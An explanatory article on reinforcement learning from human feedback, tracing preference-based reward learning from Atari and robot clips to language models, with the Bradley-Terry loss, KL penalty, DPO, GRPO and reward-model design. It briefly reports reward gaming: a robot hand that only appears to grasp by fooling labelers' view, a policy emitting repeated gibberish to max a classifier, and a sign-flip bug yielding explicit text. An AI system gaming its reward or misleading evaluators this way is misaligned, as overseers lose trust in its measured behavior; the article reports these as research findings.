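# Adapting preference-based reward learning to language models: prompts, completions and comparison interfaces

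## Learning a reward from comparisons in Atari and simulated robotics

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning system on people's judgments of its behavior. A person picks the better of two examples of the system's behavior. A separate neural network learns to predict such choices, and the system then trains to produce behavior that this network scores highly. Researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that the method could train agents to play video games and control simulated robots. From 2019 researchers applied it to text, and it became widely known through the chatbot ChatGPT. Most of the mathematics stayed the same, but much of the practical design had to change because comparing two written answers is different from comparing two short video clips.

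### Policies, rewards and language models

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The agent's policy is a function that gives the probability of each available action in a given state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, the two actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 while the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings widely. Over many attempts, the policy shifts towards heating a cold room because that brings more reward. In harder tasks, a neural network serves as the policy.

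A language model is a neural network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and sampling one token after another produces a passage. The starting text is the prompt, written x, and the text the model produces is the completion, written y. A model trained only to predict text continues whatever it receives. Lambert prompted one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The completion named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and calendar facts, much like the stray text at the bottom of a web page. A model that had also been trained with RLHF and related methods named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

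### A reward that nobody can write down

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks whose reward, unlike the thermostat's, cannot be written in one line. For a robot scrambling an egg, the reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the intention will often reward behavior that nobody wanted. A person could demonstrate some tasks instead, but cannot easily demonstrate how a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body should move. A person also cannot score everything the agent does, because these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

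Christiano and colleagues collected a small number of human judgments, fitted a reward function to them, and let the agent train on that function for as long as it needed. Earlier researchers had tried the same basic idea on small problems, usually with hand-coded task features, and Christiano and colleagues mainly scaled it up.

The system has three parts that run at the same time. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward. Meanwhile, the software cuts pairs of short clips from the recorded behavior and sends them to a person to compare. The person's answers go into a database, on which a network called the reward predictor (the "reward model" in later work on text) trains continuously. The agent receives each updated version of the predictor immediately, so the reward it is trained on keeps changing.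 Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient algorithms, which others had used successfully with changing rewards. They used advantage actor-critic for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization for the robots.

They also took care to keep the agent from learning the goal in other ways. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens and hid from the agent when episodes ended, because ending an episode when the robot falls over would signal that falling is bad.

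### What the labeler does

The labelers were contractors paid to compare two clips shown side by side, and they knew nothing about the algorithm. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, show the screen for the game Qbert, with four buttons under the clips: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, and can't tell. Labelers could give the same answers faster with the arrow keys.

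Labelers received short instructions. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes, then had to pick the clip "in which better things happen", judging only by events visible in the clip. The instructions for the robot tasks gave explicit priorities. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, movement to the right came first and height broke ties.

Christiano and colleagues stored each answer as a triple (σ¹, σ², μ), where σ¹ and σ² are the clips and μ is a pair of weights that sum to one. Choosing the left clip gives μ = (1, 0), and choosing the right clip gives (0, 1). The tie button gives (0.5, 0.5), which pushes the predictor towards equal scores for the two clips. The "can't tell" button is for clips that the labeler does not understand, and the software discards those pairs.

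### From choices to a reward

The reward predictor assigns a number r̂(o, a) to each step of a clip, where o is what the agent observed at that step and a is the action it took. To connect these numbers with a person's choice, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. They summed the predicted rewards along each clip and set the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to

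$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

If R₁ and R₂ are the two sums, this equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))), the logistic function of their difference. The Elo system in chess likewise estimates the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

If the predictor gives every step of one 25-step Atari clip a reward of 0.08 and every step of another 25-step clip a reward of 0.04, the rewards sum to 2 and 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the labeler picks the first clip is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

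Training then adjusts the predictor to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Write p for the predicted probability that the labeler prefers clip 1 of a pair, and μ₁ and μ₂ for the two weights in the stored answer. The quantity to minimize is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the stored pairs:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[ \mu_1 \ln p + \mu_2 \ln (1 - p) \big]$$

In the example, picking clip 1 adds −ln 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. Picking clip 2 adds 1.31, and the next update will raise the rewards in clip 2 and lower those in clip 1. A tie adds 0.81, and the loss on that pair reaches its minimum of 0.69 only when the two clips' summed rewards are equal.

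The labeler judges a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step. Summing the predicted rewards over each clip lets the predictor learn per-step rewards from these judgments. If clips in which an enemy ship explodes keep winning, whatever else they contain, the best fit assigns the reward to the explosions. The formula assumes that the timing of events within a clip doesn't matter. It also depends only on the difference between the two sums, so adding a constant to the reward at every step of two equally long clips changes nothing, and the comparisons can't determine the reward's overall level. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predictor's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the agent trained on it.

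Christiano and colleagues also adjusted the formula for human error. Under the plain formula, the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero as the difference between the clips grows, but people press the wrong key at some steady rate however obvious the comparison. The adjusted formula therefore assumes a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, which amounts to a 5% chance of a wrong answer even on the clearest pair. This barely changes the 0.73 above, which becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71. The adjustment matters more when the difference is large. If the two sums differ by 10 and the labeler presses the wrong key, the loss for that answer is 10 under the plain formula and 3 under the adjusted one, so a single mistake can distort the reward much less.

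*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested two algorithms of this family on simulated robots, with a program in place of the labeler. When the program gave the wrong answer one time in ten, the trained agents often performed poorly. On the harder of the two walking tasks, which used a four-legged robot, a program that could declare ties or skip pairs was more useful than one that always picked a winner.

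### Three predictors and the choice of pairs

A few hundred or a few thousand answers is little data for a neural network, and a single predictor may fit noise in it. Christiano and colleagues trained three predictors, each on its own random sample of the answers drawn with replacement, and averaged their normalized outputs to get the agent's reward. They also held back a share of the data for each predictor to check for overfitting, and adjusted the regularization accordingly.

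The software also used the three predictors to choose which pairs to show the labeler. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as the labeler would see, had each predictor forecast the labeler's choice for every pair, and sent on the pairs where the forecasts varied most. For example, if the predictors put the probability that the labeler prefers the left clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair goes to the labeler. If all three put it at 0.55, the pair is not sent, because the predictors already agree, even though each forecast is close to even.

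Choosing pairs on which the reward predictors disagree is sensible, but its record is mixed. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) saw no improvement over random choice and dropped the method because it slowed down the reward updates. Lee and colleagues did find an advantage on their four-legged robot, even though the pairs selected this way produced more ties, but a result from one task with simulated answers is weak evidence for a general rule. Disagreement is also only a proxy for how informative a query would be. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, point out that the ideal query would maximize the expected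 gain in information, and they list this as an open research problem.

The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. Gathering every comparison at the start worked badly, which is why the three processes have to run together. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from an untrained policy, and for Atari the first 500 did. The rate of questions then fell by about half by the time the agent had taken twice as many steps. On Atari, the predictor trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, to give proper weight to the agent's newer behavior.

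### How long a clip should be

Clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robotics experiments and 1.7 seconds in the Atari experiments. Christiano and colleagues chose these lengths based on how long people took to answer. Evaluation time grew roughly in proportion to clip length for longer clips, but shortening very short clips saved almost no time because labelers spent most of it working out what they were looking at. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip length at which evaluation time was still roughly proportional to length.

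The researchers chose the clip length to make good use of labelers' time. Longer clips gave the predictor more information per comparison but less per frame. With clips shorter than the chosen length, labelers spent time getting oriented and provided little information in return. Beyond that length, each extra second of footage added the same amount of labeling time but less and less information. The researchers also tried single frames on the robot tasks and concluded that they would have needed far more comparisons to reach the same results. Compared with earlier work, which had asked people to compare whole trajectories, short clips allowed about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time.

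Labelers took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average, so 700 comparisons take about 35 minutes to an hour. But an answer that picks a winner provides at most one bit of information, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that each person provides only a few hundred bits per hour.

### Results

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a built-in reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used afterwards to measure its performance. For comparison, they trained other agents directly on the built-in reward, and others on "synthetic" answers from a program that always preferred the clip with more built-in reward.

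On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic answers they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward also credits behavior that usually leads to a reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the Ant task, where they were clearly better. The instructions for that task had told labelers to prefer a robot standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

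Atari was harder than simulated robotics. The human experiments used 5,500 comparisons per game. Human labels mostly did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, often matching a synthetic run that used 40% fewer labels. Even with synthetic labels, the agent never matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Breakout or Space Invaders. On Qbert, the agent with human labels failed to clear the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human labels beat the one with access to the score. An agent exploring at random rarely manages to overtake a car, so it learns little from the true reward, whereas labelers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

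These human results are tentative because each comes from a single run, while the synthetic curves average three or five, and because one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks. Human hints also help less reliably than the Ant and Enduro results suggest. In the 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues, human labels beat synthetic ones in one game and did clearly worse in three. They found that labelers had favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and that the resulting reward trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behavior.

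The method was meant for goals with no built-in reward, and its best-known demonstration is a backflip. The researchers themselves answered 900 comparisons, and the simulated robot Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. Answering the comparisons took under an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked but produced a less elegant flip. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to keep level with the other cars instead of passing them.

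The same announcement describes a failure that more comparisons would not have fixed. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The labelers approved, so the predictor rewarded this behavior. The predictor can only learn what labelers believe they see. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier for the labelers to judge.

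The method was fairly inexpensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run required about $25 of computing and $36 for five hours of labeling at the US minimum wage. Labelers saw less than 1% of what the agent did.

### Where clips differ from text

Several conditions that made this method work are specific to clips, most obviously the speed of comparison. A clip lasts a second and a half, and the experimenters could choose the length that made the best use of the labeler's time. Written answers take longer to compare because the labeler has to read both, and the mistake in one may be in its last line.

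The clips in a pair also usually began from different situations. Christiano and colleagues could not reset the game or the robot to an arbitrary point, so one clip might show an agent with three lives on an advanced level and the other an agent about to lose its last life. They told labelers to judge only what happened after the clip began, and to count the play as average if the agent was already dead at the start. Text avoids this problem because a language model can produce any number of completions from the same prompt.

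The agent also started untrained. Its first clips showed a robot twitching or a spaceship firing at random, which gave a labeler little basis for choosing between them. Ibarz and colleagues regarded this as one of the method's two main weaknesses, because random behavior covers little of the game and the clips are too alike for comparisons to be informative. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone and needed recordings of expert play to get started. A language model, by contrast, has trained on an enormous amount of text before its first comparison, so its early completions are already sentences that a person can read and disagree with.

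## Text generation as a reinforcement learning problem

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, applied the method to text. Their policy was GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they trained it separately for four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, and labelers picked the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The remaining two tasks were summarizing news articles and summarizing Reddit posts.

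### One completion, one reward

In this formulation, the prompt is the starting state and each token is an action. GPT-2 picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,257. The state after each action is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the episode ends when the completion ends. The reward model scores the prompt and whole completion once, at the end, as r(x, y), whereas the Atari predictor gave a reward at every step.

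In text generation, each action only adds a token to the end of the text until the completion is over, whereas an Atari game reacts to what the agent does. The next prompt comes from a dataset, regardless of what the model has just written. The episode therefore resembles a single choice followed by a single reward, which reinforcement learning researchers call a bandit problem, and Lambert describes RLHF in these terms. The choice is among all possible completions. A 24-token continuation can take more than 10¹¹² forms, so the policy can't compare them all and has to generate a completion token by token.

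Reinforcement learning algorithms usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which makes the agent favor earlier rewards. With γ = 0.99, the reward at the end of a 75-token summary would count for less than half its value when the algorithm adjusts the first token, even though the labeler judged the summary as a whole. Ziegler and colleagues avoid discounting by setting γ to 1. Lambert describes this common choice as a way to have the algorithm treat every token as part of the same action.

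A single reward at the end doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) continued the work on Reddit posts with larger models and used a second network, the value function, to help identify these tokens. The value function estimates the reward still to come for an unfinished summary, and a token gets credit if the estimate rises after it is added.

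Both groups trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO samples completions for a batch of prompts, obtains their rewards, and raises the probability of the tokens in completions that earned more reward than expected. Ziegler and colleagues ran it for two million completions per model, while people supplied between a few thousand and 60,000 comparisons.

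### Starting from a pretrained model

Unlike the untrained Atari agents, GPT-2 could already write plausible prose because it had been trained on a large collection of web pages. For the two style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues then trained it further on books.

Reinforcement learning can also make a competent policy worse. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network because early value updates to shared parameters could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. The reward is a larger danger. It covers only what the reward model has learned to score, so an algorithm that maximizes it won't necessarily preserve grammar or anything else that doesn't raise the score.

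Ziegler and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the starting model, which they wrote as ρ, as a reference. This reference model gives a probability to any piece of text, so it can be used to measure how far the policy has moved from ordinary writing. Jaques and colleagues had used the same idea in 2017 to fine-tune models that generate sequences.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The policy π trains on the reward model's score minus a penalty:

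$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to completion y after prompt x. The logarithm is natural, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the reward model gives a continuation a score of 1.5, β is 0.05 and the log-ratio is 12. The penalty is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, so R = 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward model so that completions from the reference model have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so this continuation scores 1.5 standard deviations above that mean. A log-ratio of 12 means that the policy is e¹² (about 163,000) times as likely as the reference model to write it.

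A log-ratio of 12 is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, and the log-ratio is therefore a sum over tokens. Over 24 tokens, it averages 0.5 per token, so the policy gives each token about 1.65 times the probability that the reference model does. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually deduct each token's share of the penalty at that token and add the reward model's score at the last one.

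The log-ratio can be negative for a single completion, which turns the penalty into a small bonus. The average log-ratio over the policy's own completions is never negative, because it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which gives the KL penalty its name. Its unit here is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

Two runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

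$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}(\pi_t, \rho) - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

The clip function limits the relative error to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the policy has drifted to 15, the controller clips the relative error from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. If the policy is at 9 nats, β falls by 1%. The targets were 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. For summaries, the researchers kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

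### The policy that the formula favors

The policy with the highest average R has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy π_opt assigns each completion the reference model's probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with the score and divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert gives the derivation. For any policy π, the average of R on a prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π_opt). The policy affects only the KL term, which is never negative and is zero only when π and π_opt are the same.

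If two completions are equally probable under the reference model and have scores of 1.5 and 1.4, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 produces the higher-scoring one e¹, or about 2.7, times as often as the other. With β = 0.05, the ratio is e², or about 7.4. If the scores differ by a full point, the ratio at β = 0.05 is e²⁰, about 485 million. A small β therefore makes the optimal policy very sensitive to the reward model's scores, including its mistakes.

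The multiplication also means that the optimal policy can't write a sequence if the reference model gives it zero probability. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, language models rarely give exactly zero, but the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. This kind of training mostly raises the probability of some sequences that the model could already write.

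Nobody can compute this policy by listing every completion, so Ziegler and colleagues estimated its reward on an artificial task by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training samples, PPO fell well short of the best reward possible at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### Three reasons for the penalty

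The full reward is r(x, y) + β log ρ(y|x) − β log π(y|x). The last term is higher for completions that the policy π is less likely to generate. It acts as an entropy bonus, a common device in reinforcement learning, and discourages the policy from converging on a single answer.

The penalty also keeps the policy's output close to the text on which the reward model was trained. If labelers compared only samples from GPT-2, the reward model has to extrapolate to score very different text, and without the penalty, training would push the policy toward text whose scores are mistakenly high.

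In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers about happiness or vividness and relied on the reference model to keep continuations coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues, whose labelers judged the overall quality of a summary, list only the other two purposes of the penalty.

Without the penalty, a policy can earn a high reward for nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon product reviews and used its log odds that a text was positive as the reward, with no human labelers. When they left out the penalty, the policy answered different prompts with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave this output a score of about 8, equivalent to 99.97% confidence that it was positive.

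The researchers then tried an entropy bonus alone, which still encourages variety but doesn't use the reference model. The output became more varied but was still gibberish, and it received the same near-perfect score. The comparison with the reference model keeps the text readable.

### Giving the text an ending

An Atari clip can stop anywhere, but a sentence that breaks off halfway is hard to judge. In the style tasks, the policy always wrote exactly 24 tokens, so its text could easily end mid-clause.

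For the labelers, Ziegler and colleagues chose book excerpts that began and ended with a period. They sampled continuations until one had a period between tokens 16 and 24, and cut it off there. They called this rule a crude approximation to the end of a sentence, chosen because it was easy to build into the training loop. For summaries, the policy could write up to 75 tokens, and the researchers kept samples with a line break between tokens 55 and 75 and cut them at the break. They also shortened articles to end at a line break, so that labelers read whole sentences.

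Discarding unsuitable samples works when collecting data for labelers, but the policy must learn to produce the ending itself. During reinforcement learning, any continuation without a period in the right place, or any summary without a suitable line break, received a fixed score of −1 instead of the reward model's score. This is one standard deviation below the reward model's average score for completions from the reference model.

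The rule constrained length as well as punctuation, since a good summary of 40 tokens could still incur the −1 penalty. Stiennon and colleagues ended the episode more naturally, when the model produced its end-of-text token, a special token that marks the end of a document, so the policy decided when to stop. They limited summaries to 48 tokens and trained on posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens.

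### What 5,000 comparisons taught

In each comparison for the style tasks, a labeler chose the best of four continuations. For each task, Ziegler and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 such choices among samples from the reference model. They then tested each model against other models on 1,024 new excerpts, and three labelers decided each comparison by majority vote.

| Model trained on 5,000 comparisons, against | Happy continuations | Descriptive continuations |
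|---|---|---|
| The reference model | 88% to 12% | 86% to 14% |
| A model trained on the review classifier | 77% to 23% | not tested |
| A model trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% to 52% | 47% to 53% |
| A model trained on 5,000 comparisons that people kept making as the policy changed | 50% to 50% | 48% to 52% |

Using four times as much data made almost no difference, and neither did collecting new comparisons during training. Performance dropped only with fewer than 5,000 comparisons. GPT-2 probably already had most of the ability it needed to write cheerful and descriptive prose, so the comparisons were needed only to specify that style. Summarization took up to 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting models mostly copied sentences from the source.

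The 77% result shows the benefit of using human labelers, who could judge what counts as happy in a story. The review classifier measures positive sentiment in product reviews reasonably well, but the model trained on it used some of the language of reviews in fiction. In one sample, a character facing a tense confrontation announces that she loves the whole room.

The samples also suggest that the policy learned a fairly narrow way of expressing happiness. In one prompt, three frightened people arrive at a police station, and the officer smiles at them in all three published continuations from the trained model. In another scene, with different characters, someone again smiles in all three continuations. The penalty kept the sentences natural but did not stop the policy from repeating the same device.

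These percentages come from one training run per model, and Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off one set of results because they had no estimate of how much runs vary. The labelers who judged the final models came from the same workforce that supplied the training data. The researchers called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because the policy may have reached a high win rate by learning to exploit these labelers' habits.

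### The flipped sign

During the project, a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. An error like this would normally produce nonsense. If the sign of the whole of R flips, the penalty turns into a bonus for moving away from the reference model, and the policy leaves ordinary language behind. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so for the penalty the two reversals canceled out. The policy was in effect maximizing

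$$-r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

The policy still had to write like GPT-2, but now it was trained to produce the continuations that labelers would like least. The instructions for choosing happy continuations told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if its tone was positive. The reward model had learned this, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

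The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the assembly line, since the labelers were reading the policy's output and could have seen that something was wrong. The penalty did not protect against this because it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not whether the text is acceptable.

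### How the optimization step has changed

Most RLHF systems in 2026 still penalize KL divergence from a reference model, according to Lambert. The reference is now usually a model already trained on written examples to follow instructions, whereas Ziegler and colleagues used one trained only to continue text. Reinforcement learning has also become one part of a longer process. Several developers now use it to train a set of specialist models, then train a single model to reproduce their skills.

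One widely used alternative removes reinforcement learning altogether. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference in reward between two completions to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore replaces the reward model's score with β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] and fits the policy directly to the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Lambert considers such methods far simpler but finds that reinforcement learning still performs better, for reasons he admits are hard to quantify.

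Where developers kept reinforcement learning, many replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several completions for each prompt and compares each with the rest of the group, so it doesn't need a value function. Common implementations also move the KL penalty from the reward to the training loss. With the usual estimate of the penalty, this move changes the direction in which the penalty pushes the policy, because training software can't differentiate through the random sampling of tokens.

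Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the two placements on mathematics problems. Ziegler's version, with the plain log-ratio in the reward, gave the correct gradient on average and did better on every test. Its relative advantage over the usual GRPO version averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training material for Qwen2.5-7B, and 16% and 4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For both models, a program supplied the reward by checking the final answer, so the experiment doesn't show which placement works better with a reward model trained on human comparisons.

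Researchers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several papers from 2025 that report better performance without it, and Shah and colleagues got better results with smaller values of β. However, they also found that the penalty could stabilize training when the completions came from an outdated copy of the policy. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) calls removing the penalty "often unwise" because rewards are sparse and the number of possible outputs is huge, but accepts that a fixed reference model limits what the policy can learn.

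Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the kind of reward. A program that checks a numerical answer is hard to fool with strange text, so the penalty is less necessary. A reward model can give gibberish a high score, as the review classifier did. Reinforcement learning may also limit drift without any penalty, because the policy trains on text it already tends to write. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which models trained this way stayed closer to their starting point and forgot less than models trained on fixed examples.

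Some researchers keep the penalty but update the reference model. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a long training run on reasoning tasks periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy, so that the policy could keep improving without losing the penalty's stabilizing effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested such resets with a learned reward model. Gradually lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference worked better still. The researchers explain that each reset holds the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable, whereas a lower β lets the policy move further from the original reference.

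## A reward model that reads a prompt and a completion

The reward model behind these methods is itself a modified language model. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that represents the text up to that point. Its last layer normally turns the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers become the probabilities of the next token. To build a reward model, researchers replace that layer with a linear layer that has a single output, often called a scalar head:

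$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h + b$$

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the completion, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The hidden state of the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used has 1,280 numbers, so the head has 1,281 parameters, compared with 774 million in the model. Training adjusts the whole network, not only the head.

The head uses the last token because a language model works from left to right, so only the hidden state at the end can depend on the entire text. The typical implementation that Lambert gives skips the padding that makes all texts in a batch equally long and finds the last real token of each text, usually the end-of-text token. The network also produces an output at each earlier token, but the standard recipe discards these outputs both in training and in use, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points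 out.

The prompt and the completion enter the network as one continuous text. For Stiennon and colleagues, that text consisted of the name of the Reddit forum, the title, the post, the label "TL;DR:" and finally the summary. The network processes the text once with the chosen summary and once with the rejected one, and the loss for the pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

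where y_c is the chosen completion, y_r is the rejected one and σ is the logistic function. This is the Atari loss with one score per text in place of the summed rewards of a clip. The same idea extends to choices among more than two completions.

### Many parameters and few labels

The Atari predictors started with random weights and learned from a few thousand answers. Judging a summary requires understanding language, so Ziegler and colleagues started their reward model from the reference model and gave random values only to the head. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model already trained on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They drew the head's weights at random, with a smaller spread for longer hidden states, which keeps wider networks from starting with larger scores.

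Even with this start, there are few labels for the size of the network. A choice between two summaries carries at most one bit of information, so the roughly 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released carry at most about 8 kilobytes. Their larger main model, which they trained on these comparisons, had 6.7 billion parameters.

A network of this size can memorize its training pairs. If it sees the same pair repeatedly, it can keep lowering the loss by widening the score difference, even when the labeler pressed the wrong button. A difference of 1 in favor of the labeler's choice contributes 0.31 to the loss, and a difference of 5 contributes 0.007. Both groups therefore trained for a single epoch, or one pass over the data, which Lambert describes as the most common practice. When Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model during reinforcement learning, they started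 again from the reference model each time, attached a new random head and made one pass over all the labels collected so far, so no version of the reward model trained on the same label twice.

With only one pass through the data, chance has more influence on the result. Stiennon and colleagues found that the random seed affected the reward model by setting both the order of the data and the starting values of the head. They tried between 3 and 10 seeds for each configuration and kept the model that did best on held-out comparisons. For this selection, they used only comparisons in which the labeler's confidence was above a threshold, set for each labeler so that the researchers expected to agree with 80% of the labels. Christiano and colleagues had dealt with the same problem in Atari by averaging three predictors instead of choosing one.

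Larger reward models were more accurate, even with so few labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. At those rates, making the model four times as large improves accuracy slightly more than using eight times as many comparisons. Part of the reason is probably that a larger language model already represents more of what makes one summary better than another, so it has less to learn from the comparisons.

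### Separate networks for the policy and the reward model

The policy and the reward model start from the same language model, so it seems wasteful to keep two copies. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a single network with two outputs, one for the next token and one for the score. They hoped that reinforcement learning would improve the reward model along with the policy, which would make the reward model harder to exploit. A shared network would also need one pass through each text instead of two.

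Several attempts to train the reward model and the policy with shared parameters failed. The policy trained on 2 million completions, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels, or one for every 33 completions. The reward model needed many passes over its labels to stay accurate as the policy's training changed the shared parameters, and those repeated passes made it overfit.

Stiennon and colleagues also used a separate value function, which they initialized from the reward model. Their policy, reward model and value function were all the same size. Counting the frozen reference model, a run with 6.7 billion parameters per network involves almost 27 billion in total. Reinforcement learning at this size took about 320 GPU-days.

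### What same-prompt comparisons leave open

As with Atari clips of equal length, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. In text, more than one constant is free, because both completions in a comparison answer the same prompt. Let f(x) be any function of the prompt, and add it to every score:

$$\big(r(x, y_c) + f(x)\big) - \big(r(x, y_r) + f(x)\big) = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

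Adding the same offset to the reward of every completion of a prompt leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either. Each prompt can have its own offset, and no number of comparisons between completions of the same prompt can determine it.

Suppose a dataset contains two prompts, a request for the capital of Australia (prompt A) and a request for a geometry proof (prompt B). A labeler has compared two completions for each. The second reward model below gives the same scores as the first, except that it adds 3 to both scores for prompt B.

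| Completion | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, chosen | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Prompt A, rejected | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompt B, chosen | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Prompt B, rejected | −1.5 | 1.5 |

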